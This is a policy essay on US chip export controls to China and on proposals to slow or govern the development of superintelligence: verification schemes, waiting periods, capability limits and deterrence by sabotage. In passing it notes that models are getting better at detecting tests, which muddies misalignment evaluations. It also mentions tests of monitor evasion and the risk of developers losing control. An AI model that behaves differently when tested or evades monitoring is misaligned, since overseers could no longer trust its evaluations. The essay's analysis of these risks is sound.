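The clearest argument for selling chips that depends on superintelligence being far off is Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (February 2026). It starts from the premise, shared by both sides, that chip policy depends largely on whether AI progress will accelerate towards superintelligence or level off. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman had written the same in January. The commentary accepts that a blockade might have made sense if superintelligence had been imminent. But it says AI scaling "seems to have hit a wall", with only modest gains on some benchmarks, and that the leading models had become commodities that differ mainly in price and ease of use.

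Results since then refute this premise. The best score on FrontierMath had more than doubled by September, and METR's time horizon kept growing quickly. The leading models aren't interchangeable either. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that in November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on an index of many benchmarks, while the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Recent changes to the index slightly disadvantage Chinese models, but probably don't explain the 18-point gap.

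Fast progress in 2026 doesn't prove that superintelligence is imminent. Someone can accept all these results and still expect it in the 2040s, perhaps because they share Naam's doubts about how well AI does real work. That person could still agree with the commentary's conclusion, but not for the reason it gives.

Part of the paper's case doesn't depend on AI progress stalling. The paper argues that export controls shut American companies out of the world's largest chip market and let Chinese chips take their place, and that Chinese companies have built popular models anyway. Its best example is Zhipu's GLM-5, which it says codes about as well as comparable American models and relies entirely on Chinese chips.

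That example looks weaker now because the new limits on overseas computing threaten to delay Zhipu's next model, and those limits would hardly affect a company that used only Chinese chips. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* also describes a study of leading Chinese open models that found numerical patterns suggesting their developers trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. So the success of Chinese models is better evidence that the controls have gaps than that chips don't matter.

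### Keeping China on American technology

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is most concerned about the lost market. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he told the Senate that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. Two days earlier, he had told two House committees that keeping American suppliers out would give Huawei a protected market in which to expand and set technical standards. "We cannot make the same mistake we made with 5G," he said, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Huawei is a leading maker of 5G network equipment and has no comparable American rival.

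Huang argues that selling chips to China makes developers there depend on American technology, brings in revenue that pays for American research, and deprives Huawei of sales it needs in order to improve.

Dependence on Nvidia's chips comes mainly from CUDA, the software developers use to program them. Nvidia has refined it for nearly two decades, and engineers who have learned it are reluctant to switch. CNAS's *Selling AI Chips Won’t Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* (2025) accepts this but compares selling chips to selling generators rather than electricity. The manufacturer doesn't control how the owner uses a generator, and the owner can later replace it with another brand. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both relied on Nvidia's chips at first and have since moved most of their work to other chips, without any government telling them to. DeepSeek is now moving its software from CUDA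 to Huawei's equivalent.

Dependence also takes years to benefit the United States, because it helps only once Chinese developers have a good alternative and choose Nvidia anyway. Epoch AI expects China's memory shortage to ease by 2030, so until around then most Chinese developers would want Nvidia's chips whether or not they already depended on them.

Some people hope to use China's dependence on American chips as leverage. In a podcast interview quoted in The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), Louis-Vincent Gave, who runs the financial firm Gavekal, compared the strategy to a drug dealer's. Once the Chinese are "hooked", he said, "we have power over them". But a seller can only threaten to withhold future chips. If superintelligence arrived in 2028, the chips sold in 2027 would still be running, and withholding new ones would come too late.

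A supplier can cut off access to rented chips, as the November rule may force some data centres to do. The dependence argument therefore supports renting chips to China better than selling them. The case for renting holds even if superintelligence is near, provided the government cuts off the service before a Chinese company finishes training the model it wants.

Selling H200s to China currently brings in little money for research. In the quarter to July 2026, H200 shipments to China brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. TTNews' *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval* cites an estimate that China could buy $10 billion of H200s a year if its government allowed it.

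Nvidia doesn't need extra customers while its best chips are scarce. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. Nvidia replied that the rule would not affect its total revenue because it had so many orders waiting for its newer chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). A sale to China therefore adds much to Nvidia's research budget only if the chips are already in stock or supply has overtaken demand. Even then, money earned in 2027 would mostly improve chips that go on sale around 2030, because engineers take about two years to design a chip after settling its specification.

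David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued that selling China "lagging" chips would take market share from Huawei. Officials thought Huawei could already match the H200 by linking hundreds of its own processors. But as long as Chinese companies buy everything Huawei can make, H200s add to China's supply rather than replacing Huawei's chips. China gets the computing power at once, while any damage to Huawei comes years later, after lost sales have left it less to spend on new designs.

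The Chinese government hasn't cooperated with the plan. Four days after President Trump announced the H200 decision, Sacks said China seemed to have worked out the strategy and was rejecting the chips. China was then considering up to $70 billion in support for its own chip industry. Trump later said that China "chose not to" approve the purchases because it wanted to develop its own chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump says China is blocking Nvidia H200 purchases despite US approval*. Amodei had argued in January 2026 that China would build its own industry whatever the United States did, and that chip sales would only help it in the meantime. The refusals are good evidence for his claim that China would build its own industry regardless.

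Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that the controls speed up China's efforts to make its own advanced chips and to build supply chains that future controls can't reach. He may be right about the original controls, although China was subsidising its chip industry long before 2022. But China kept pursuing independence after the United States loosened the rules, so loosening them further probably wouldn't slow those efforts. Ding also writes that these drawbacks matter more if AI takes at least a decade to have a major effect, so this argument also depends on superintelligence arriving late.

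Woodhouse points out in *The AI Race With China Is a Lie* that Sacks warned the United States would lose its place as the world's leading country if it lost the AI race, yet wanted to sell chips to its rival. These views are consistent if the race lasts long enough for China to become dependent on American chips, but much harder to reconcile if it ends in 2028.

### How quickly controls work

If superintelligence arrives in 2027 or 2028, policies about who builds chip factories will make no difference, because a new factory takes several years to build. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in 2020 and needed more than four years to start large-scale production there. But chip controls differ widely in how long they take to have an effect, so an early date does not make all chip policy futile, though some opponents of controls conclude that it does. The table gives rough estimates for controls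 that start in December 2026.

| What the United States restricts | What has to happen first | First effect on Chinese AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | The 90-day grace period ends | Early 2027 |
| Chips for running finished models | Buyers would have needed 6–12 months to get and install them | Mid to late 2027 |
| Chips for training new models | Training and testing would have taken another 6–18 months | End of 2027 to mid-2029 |
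| Chipmaking equipment | Factories fall behind, then chips, then models | About 2031 |

The last row has a precedent. China has been unable to buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines since 2019, and by about 2023 the lack of them was clearly limiting SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. The effect on models trained on SMIC's chips would come a year or two later.

Someone who expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 should therefore expect little effect from new equipment controls and only a modest effect from refusing to sell chips. Refusing could still matter if takeoff lasted a year or two, because chips installed in late 2027 could run AI researchers during that time. The same delays would apply to any benefit China got from a sale, so they make the decision less important without making selling a better choice. They also suggest that a government expecting superintelligence very soon should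 worry more about who is using existing chips than about where new ones go.

Others object that chips will always reach whoever pays most. Smugglers and foreign data centres do supply nearly half of China's computing power, but controls don't need to be perfect to be useful. Western sanctions have forced Russia to accept lower prices for its oil, even though they haven't stopped it from selling. Similarly, smuggled chips cost more and come in smaller batches.

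### Copying the leader

Copying American models weakens chip controls no matter when superintelligence arrives. American companies use more than half of their computing power for reinforcement learning and related methods, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Their models' answers contain much of what the models learned this way, so rivals can train on the answers instead of repeating the work. Anthropic says that five Chinese companies collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. DeepSeek's own models illustrate what copying can do. When the company trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its best one, the small model's score on a maths test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

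Besides distilling American models, Chinese laboratories can adopt methods that American ones have already proved, buy the same specialised training data, or read about promising ideas. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* calls all of this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind someone else, and estimates that it has roughly halved the American lead. The Institute for Progress found a similar effect for distillation alone. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) also separate what China can do by itself from what it gets from the United States. They think distillation deserves the most attention because it may be both important and fairly easy to stop.

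Companies have recently made distillation harder. Anthropic says its new measures have cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90–99% and may cost it 5–7% of its revenue, though it warns that the measures may not keep working. A source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* says better safeguards are part of the reason Zhipu's next model is late. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model.

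Distillation would probably also become less useful during a takeoff. A rival can only distill a model it can query, and a company whose AI was rapidly improving its own successors might not give outsiders access to it. Some researchers at Chinese labs also say that recursive self-improvement may require sophisticated infrastructure that companies relying on distillation won't have.

A rival that stole an unreleased model's weights would have the same AI as the model's owner, and it wouldn't even need to steal them if a company or government published them. But the rival would still need chips to run many copies, so the ease of copying models is a poor reason to sell chips, though it is a strong reason to protect the models.

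Blocking copying might also create a more independent rival in the long run. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told his staff in July that the company wouldn't use distillation to improve its models, because doing so would make it very hard to surpass the leaders. He acknowledged that ByteDance was falling behind as a result. Like the argument about Huawei, this one is weaker if superintelligence is near, because independence would take years to make up for the lost ground.

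### Is China racing?

Chip sales are less dangerous if China isn't trying to reach superintelligence first, and its refusal of the H200 is the best evidence that it isn't. A government that expected superintelligence in 2027 or 2028 would want every chip it could get, even if buying them hurt Huawei. China has instead accepted slower progress now in return for independence later, which makes most sense if it expects a long contest. It also hasn't merged its AI companies into a national project, although *AI 2027* predicted that it would have by now.

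The Chinese government's support for distillation is evidence for the same conclusion. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, which show that officials encourage distillation partly to make AI cheap enough for manufacturers to use widely. A country can reach that goal without having models close to the best.

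Qian argues that Americans often mistake China's ambitions for achievements. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025, though Americans worry about Chinese researchers going home. Leading Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much as American ones and have fewer chips for experiments.

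Qian's figures show that China is behind, though, not that it isn't trying. Chinese companies want more computing power. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put more than a million H200s in Southeast Asia, and Moonshot has been looking for chips to rent in Europe. The Chinese government could also change its mind quickly if an American company announced a superhuman AI researcher, and any chips it had already allowed in would be ready to use. So China's present restraint is only a limited reason to sell.

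Huang said on CNN in 2025 that he didn't think it mattered in the end who won the AI race. If he is right, the main argument for export controls fails no matter when superintelligence arrives. But his view is hard to believe if the first country to build superintelligence could use it to disable its rivals' AI.

### Could controls lead to war?

The argument that controls are provocative is stronger if superintelligence is near. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might act against Taiwan, where TSMC makes their chips. Either government might also consider attacking the data centres where its rival trains its best models. The essay argues that it is dangerous for governments to believe the first country to AGI gains a decisive advantage, since neither side can be sure how close the other is.

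Export controls could also remove one of China's reasons to avoid a war over Taiwan. If Chinese companies relied on chips made there, a war would cut off their supply. Tighter controls leave them with less to lose, while the United States still depends heavily on TSMC.

But selling H200s would do little to calm a government that feared American superintelligence, because the United States would still have far more computing power. An attack on Taiwan would slow American companies mainly by depriving them of later chips, and would not stop an intelligence explosion that was about to start on chips already in American data centres. This motive for war is therefore probably strongest if superintelligence is a few years away, which is also when the case for controls is strongest.

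China's known responses have been economic so far. It restricted exports of rare earths and other critical minerals in 2025, and has promised unspecified countermeasures against the November rule. It has not attacked Taiwan in four years of controls, which is mildly reassuring. But Beijing has probably never thought superintelligence was months away, so its past behavior is weak evidence of what it would do if it thought so.

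### Would an American superintelligence be safer?

The case for controls usually assumes that superintelligence would turn out better if the United States built it first. Who builds it matters a great deal because a government could use it to oppress people or dominate other countries. But no company has shown that it could control a superintelligence, and if the developer lost control of it, the developer's nationality might not matter at all.

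How much this weakens the case for controls depends on how they affect the second danger. Let $p$ be the chance that the developer loses control, whichever country it is in. Suppose controls lower the chance that China gets there first by $\Delta$, but also raise $p$ by $\delta$, for example because they make both countries race harder. If a Chinese victory would do harm $V$ and losing control would do harm $L$, the two effects roughly cancel when

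$$\delta L = \Delta (1-p) V$$

To use invented numbers, if controls make a Chinese victory 10 percentage points less likely, $p$ is 30%, and losing control would be five times as bad, the break-even value of $\delta$ is $0.10 \times 0.70 / 5$, or 1.4 percentage points. An increase in accident risk too small to measure would therefore cancel a large effect on who wins. But if controls lowered accident risk by the same 1.4 points, their total benefit would double. So someone who is very worried about losing control should care less about which country leads and more about whether a lead makes developers more careful.

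### Does a lead make AI safer?

Anthropic's *2028* argues that if the United States and China are nearly even in AI, their companies will be tempted to skip safety work to avoid falling behind, and that a comfortable American lead would ease that pressure. Anthropic also hopes for successful talks with China about AI safety.

Ding disputes this in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He isn't convinced that a large American lead would make AI safer, and cites a mathematical model of an AI race by Stuart Armstrong and others. In one version of the model, adding teams increases the danger when skill matters little, but reduces it when skill matters a lot. This only weakly supports Ding, since the result is about the number of competitors rather than the size of the leader's advantage.

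Ding's point about cooperation is stronger. Tighter chip controls make China less willing to work with the United States, and could be especially damaging if a future agreement relied on chips that can prove what their owners are using them for. American companies could build such checks into the chips they sell, but they don't control how Huawei designs its own. Ding accepts that controls might still be worthwhile, but wants their supporters to admit this drawback.

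The Cairo Review essay goes further and argues that American policy has blocked progress on international safety rules, which can't work without China. It notes that China presented its own network of AI safety organisations in Paris in February 2025. It also cites Amodei's own 2017 warning that a race between the two countries could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

Cooperation may require something closer to equality. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreement to limit strategic nuclear weapons in 1972, after the Soviet arsenal had largely caught up. A country far ahead would give up more in an equal agreement, and one that is behind may refuse an agreement that ends its chance of catching up. But a country that is sure to lose a race has good reason to want an agreement to stop the race. One treaty about a different technology isn't enough to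 tell which effect would be larger.

A lead over China also helps only if someone uses it to work on safety. American companies compete with each other too, so Anthropic could be a year ahead of every Chinese laboratory and still face pressure from OpenAI.

ChinaTalk's estimate of how much China relies on following American companies suggests that if American progress slowed, Chinese companies would probably slow down too, because they would have fewer new models to learn from. The United States might then have time for more safety work with the lead it already has, which would make the extra months from tighter controls less valuable. But the estimate also assumes that China is short of chips, so it is a better argument for keeping the present controls than for ending them.

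The table lists the main arguments for selling, including those that mostly argue against relying on controls.

| Argument | Does it need a late date? | Evidence that would decide it |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress has hit a wall | Yes | New results on benchmarks and real work; those from 2026 refute it |
| Sales keep China dependent on American technology | Yes for sold chips, less so for rented ones | Whether DeepSeek can train a leading model on Huawei's chips |
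| Sales pay for American research | Yes | Whether Nvidia has chips that nobody else wants to buy |
| Sales slow Huawei down | Yes | Whether Huawei has unsold chips, and whether China allows large imports |
| Controls come too late | No, it needs a very early one | How soon Chinese models fall further behind after the November rule |
| China can copy American models | No | How the gap changes as companies block distillation, and whether anyone steals a leading model |
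| China isn't racing | No | Whether it starts accepting H200s or merges its AI companies' efforts |
| Controls could provoke a race or a war | No | How Chinese leaders respond to new controls and to signs of an intelligence explosion |
| An American superintelligence would be no safer | No | Whether any developer can show that it can control AI much more capable than people |
| A lead doesn't make AI safer | No | Whether companies slow down when they are ahead, and whether China agrees to safety measures while controls last |

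## If superintelligence is near, should governments slow its development, speed it up or take charge of it?

People who agree that superintelligence is only a few years away recommend opposite policies. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thought AGI could arrive by 2027 and wanted the US government to run its development and stay ahead of China. Eli Lifland thinks a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and he wants AI research to pause as soon as possible. They disagree mainly about what is most likely to go wrong. Building superintelligence first makes sense if the greater danger is that a hostile government will use it. But if the greater danger is that nobody can control it, building it first protects no one, and having more time matters more than being ahead.

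Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, but he also wants developers to slow down. How much they should slow down depends on how long it would take to make superintelligence safe. Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), suggested that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland's reply, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), says that making superintelligence safe would take many years. The United States isn't nearly that far ahead of China, so Lifland concludes that a slowdown long enough to work probably needs China's agreement.

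### Plan A

The most detailed plan for such an agreement is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 and subtitled "Plan A". It is a scenario, like *AI 2027*, but the group offers it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments hadn't delayed it until 2040. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) summarises how they do it:

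1. The two governments take control of the supply of AI chips and account for 98.5% of them, using audited data centres known as "whitesites".
2. Engineers spend one to two years developing ways for each country to check what the other's chips are doing, so that neither has to trust the other.
3. In the early 2030s AI improves rapidly, with both governments watching.
4. In the mid-2030s development pauses at models about as capable as a human genius, while researchers work out how to align anything smarter.
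5. The countries then put millions of these genius-level AIs to work, and superintelligence follows in 2040.

Life would still change quickly under Plan A. In the group's economic model, world GDP grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, or roughly 70% a year, even with limits on AI and on robot production.

Checking compliance depends on tracking chips, for the same reasons that make export controls possible. Inspectors have to confirm that declared data centres are doing only what the agreement allows and that nobody is hiding other data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that physical inspections could begin immediately if governments let inspectors in. The inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left the building. Chips that can prove their location would need fewer visits, but somebody has to design that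 feature and build it in. Satellites can help find large undeclared sites.

Cameras show where a chip is but not what it is computing. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* lists the kinds of claim a country would have to prove about its computing, such as that certain chips are only running finished models, or that a training run is using the agreed code and data. Researchers are still building and piloting the tools to verify these claims, which is why Plan A allows a year or two.

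The remaining 1.5% of chips could be a problem. If the world had 100 million H100-equivalents when the agreement began, 1.5 million would be unaccounted for, nearly as many as Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025. They would hardly matter if they were scattered among thousands of owners, but they would matter if one secret project had them all, especially during the mid-2030s pause, when every declared project would be stopped. The plan also assumes that after about ten years somebody could assemble enough untraceable computing power to build superintelligence, so it can't delay superintelligence indefinitely.

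Lifland would also accept a stricter treaty, Plan S, which would allow no more than 16 H100s in any unmonitored facility. Running at half speed, they would take

$$\frac{10^{26}}{16 \times 10^{15} \times 0.5} \approx 1.25 \times 10^{10}\ \text{seconds} \approx 400\ \text{years}$$

to do the $10^{26}$ operations that would have been more than enough to train most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026. Better algorithms would shorten that, but they would have to improve several hundredfold before such a small site could train a comparable model within a year.

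Critics of Plan A mostly accept that it might be technically possible but doubt that it is politically feasible. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the plan explains in detail how governments would see what everyone's chips were doing, but has no procedure for deciding what to allow. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the concessions that would attract China, such as access to American algorithms and time for Chinese companies to catch up, are the ones Washington is least likely to make. If the United States kept a decisive advantage instead, China would see the deal as containment.

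Friedman's objection is hard to answer. Inspectors can tell each side whether the other is keeping a bargain but can't make the bargain attractive. Both governments would find it more attractive if they believed that neither could control a superintelligence, because a lead would then be worth much less. Plan A therefore needs political leaders to share the group's view of the danger, and a reader of the group's announcement noted that the scenario seems to assume this happens by 2028.

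### Six weeks, or three days

Anthropic is trying a much smaller slowdown on its own. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on security and alignment by January. Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial" because American companies rarely lead one another by more than a few months.

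In Lifland's model, holding back the training run delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks that is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's staff keep looking for better algorithms while the run waits, with help from the models they already have, and the run can then use whatever they find. Final training runs also use only a small part of research compute, so delaying one leaves most research unaffected. Amodei and Lifland can both be right, since six weeks is a lot to give up in a commercial race even though it barely slows the development of the technology.

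A waiting period would do more. Anthropic says that after training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using it to make future AI more capable. Amodei wants a law that requires all frontier companies to wait 60 to 90 days and lets an agency lengthen the wait. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effects using the AI Futures Project's model, which Lifland also used.

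| Measure | Milestone | Median delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superhuman AI researcher | 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Top-expert-dominating AI | 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
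| 60–90-day wait for every new model | Superhuman AI researcher | 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | Top-expert-dominating AI | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The waits add up because each one delays when a new model starts helping with its successor. But they add up slowly, since researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only a little worse. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six generations of Claude would separate the start of recursive self-improvement from the dangerous level. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days if all research stopped during them, more than twice the 37 days that Gould and Bostock found. Häggström thinks developers should stop altogether.

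All of these delays are far shorter than the year or two Amodei wanted. If Gould and Bostock's results extend in a straight line, a one-year delay would require a wait of about six months for every model. That is a rough guess, but the legal minimum Amodei proposes is clearly too short for his purpose unless the agency extends it.

Outsiders also can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic is the only source for both the original training date and the new one. In October, five weeks before Amodei's essay, Anthropic's share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors. A false statement there could bring legal penalties, so the delay is probably real. The 14-day rule exempts safety work, and Anthropic decides which research counts as safety. Independent evaluators working inside the company could check,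 but Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* says AI companies haven't given them the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

Mowshowitz also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. Amodei's answer would show how much of his opposition comes from fear of China and how much from confidence that Anthropic can build superintelligence safely.

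The United States could probably slow down somewhat without losing its lead. ChinaTalk estimates that limiting American companies' compute, or their use of AI in research, would use up only part of the lead. Each further step in capability takes several times as much compute, so a company that gives up half its chips loses less than half its progress. By the rough formula given earlier for chips and leads, halving American compute would set American companies back about three months. That leaves room for a slowdown of months, less than the year or two Amodei hoped for and far less than Lifland thinks necessary.

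### A speed limit for everyone

A company that slows down alone may be overtaken. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) therefore asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research, though it does not ask for a slowdown. By July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed the statement.

OpenAI proposed one such method in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's essay. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggest that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would rise as safety techniques improved, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. OpenAI says it stopped training and testing its most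 capable models in September to concentrate on safety, and that without shared standards it couldn't know whether its rivals were doing the same.

Its suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining. If $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the $i$-th word of a text before seeing it, then

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i \qquad\qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}$$

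A model that gave each correct next word a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10, and better models score lower. Unlike a limit on compute, a limit on perplexity would also cover progress from better algorithms.

Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which publishes the company's own figures and lists three drawbacks. The most serious is that reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, can make a model far more capable without changing its loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* reports Kaplan's comparison of the loss of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

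| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the much more capable o3. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar loss, so the limit could have missed most of OpenAI's progress in between.

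Kaplan also expects companies to game the measure, and to rely more on reinforcement learning if a limit covers only pretraining. Badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores, so the limit could make models less safe. Anthropic's models with more pretraining have lately scored better on its automated tests for misalignment, but they are also better at noticing when they are being tested, so the result is hard to interpret. Kaplan would combine several measures, including benchmarks of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and records of how much AI is speeding up research.

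These objections rule out using perplexity as the only limit, but not as one of several. OpenAI itself wants to combine it with other tests, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies. More importantly, OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the limit, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out.

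### The antitrust problem

Any limit that companies agree among themselves may also be illegal. American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they sell, and good intentions are a poor defence. In 1978 a society of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

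AI companies already face such a case. AP reported that on 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow talks about safety, while Altman had said safety work didn't need to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted antitrust experts in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

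The problem affects the proposals differently. A company can legally delay its own model at any time, and it can obey a law that applies to all its competitors, so Amodei's compulsory waiting period would avoid the problem. OpenAI's plan is the most exposed, although Kaplan describes a version in which each company adopts the limits individually, which may be legally safer than a joint agreement.

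The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would create an emergency power to shut down AI systems and put a new Commerce Department official in charge of enforcement. Mowshowitz warns in *AI #179 Part 2* that the bill would also permanently stop states from enforcing their own rules, so nobody could act if that official chose not to.

### A national project

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) made the best-known case for the government taking charge. He thought predicting AGI by 2027 required "merely trend extrapolation of straight lines", as quoted in Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*. He expected AI to automate AI research soon afterwards and give whoever controlled it a decisive military advantage. He also thought AI companies' security was so weak that China could steal their most important discoveries. He therefore expected the government to bring the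 leading researchers and their computers into a secure national project by 2027 or 2028. He argued that a comfortable lead would let the project slow down for safety at the most dangerous stage. In November 2024, a congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) found that much of the supply chain for such a project was exposed to Chinese surveillance or sabotage. Data centres built from existing components could contain hidden back doors, and most of the advanced chips come from Taiwan. Moving production to the United States would take years, and according to the study, the country might not have that long. A government that expects superintelligence in 2027 could take over the companies in time but couldn't replace their hardware. It could still protect model weights much better without a takeover,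 which would address part of Aschenbrenner's worry.

Other objections apply however long the project takes. A national project would give a few officials control of the most powerful technology ever built, and secrecy would make it harder for outside researchers to notice mistakes. Merging the companies would end the race between them but might intensify the one with China. Someone who mainly fears losing control of AI should support a national project only if the government would use its authority to slow development, and Aschenbrenner could not guarantee that.

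Nationalisation could also be part of a slowdown. The same reader of *AI 2040* was surprised that the scenario includes no government takeover, and doubted that a government would make a deal with China over superintelligence while letting private companies keep it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) rejected the Manhattan Project idea. It argued that a large, visible bid for superintelligence would provoke other countries to sabotage it, and called the resulting stand-off "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The paper was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

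A country threatened by a rival's project could start with spying, move on to covert cyberattacks that ruin training runs, and finally bomb data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors argued that no country would try to race ahead if it knew this. They wanted governments to make the threat clearer and safer, for example by building data centres away from cities and agreeing on which actions would lead to which responses. They also wanted tighter control of chips and model weights to keep them from terrorists.

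Deterrence needs no treaty and, unlike the other proposals, doesn't depend on which danger is greater. Other countries have reason to stop a rival from developing superintelligence either way, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it controls the system and kill everyone else if it loses control.

The usual reply is that governments wouldn't know when to act. A missile launch is visible within minutes, but AI improves gradually, and much of the progress comes from ideas rather than buildings. Even METR's team, with access to Anthropic's records, disagreed about how fast the company's research was speeding up. A foreign intelligence service would have to judge this from outside, perhaps with only a few months left to act. Its government could easily miss an intelligence explosion, or attack when none was happening.

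Sabotage may also achieve little. A cyberattack might delay a training run by weeks, and the developer could move the work elsewhere. Destroying data centres would cause a longer delay but might start a war between nuclear powers. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas deterrence by sabotage requires a country to strike first, while the harm is still hypothetical. Frightened governments probably would behave this way, so the idea is more useful as a warning than as a plan.

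### What governments have agreed

The US government has so far chosen to go fast. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the slowdown Amodei proposed in September, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that Beijing dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook".

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an independent outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the accord isn't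 legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". It also names no common auditor or test method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

The White House has since set deadlines. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The accord does not limit how capable a model may be or how fast a company may improve it. But outside auditors would help enforce such limits later, and the accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law.

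American and Chinese leaders have talked about AI twice in recent months. Most of what the public knows about the talks comes from one side's account.

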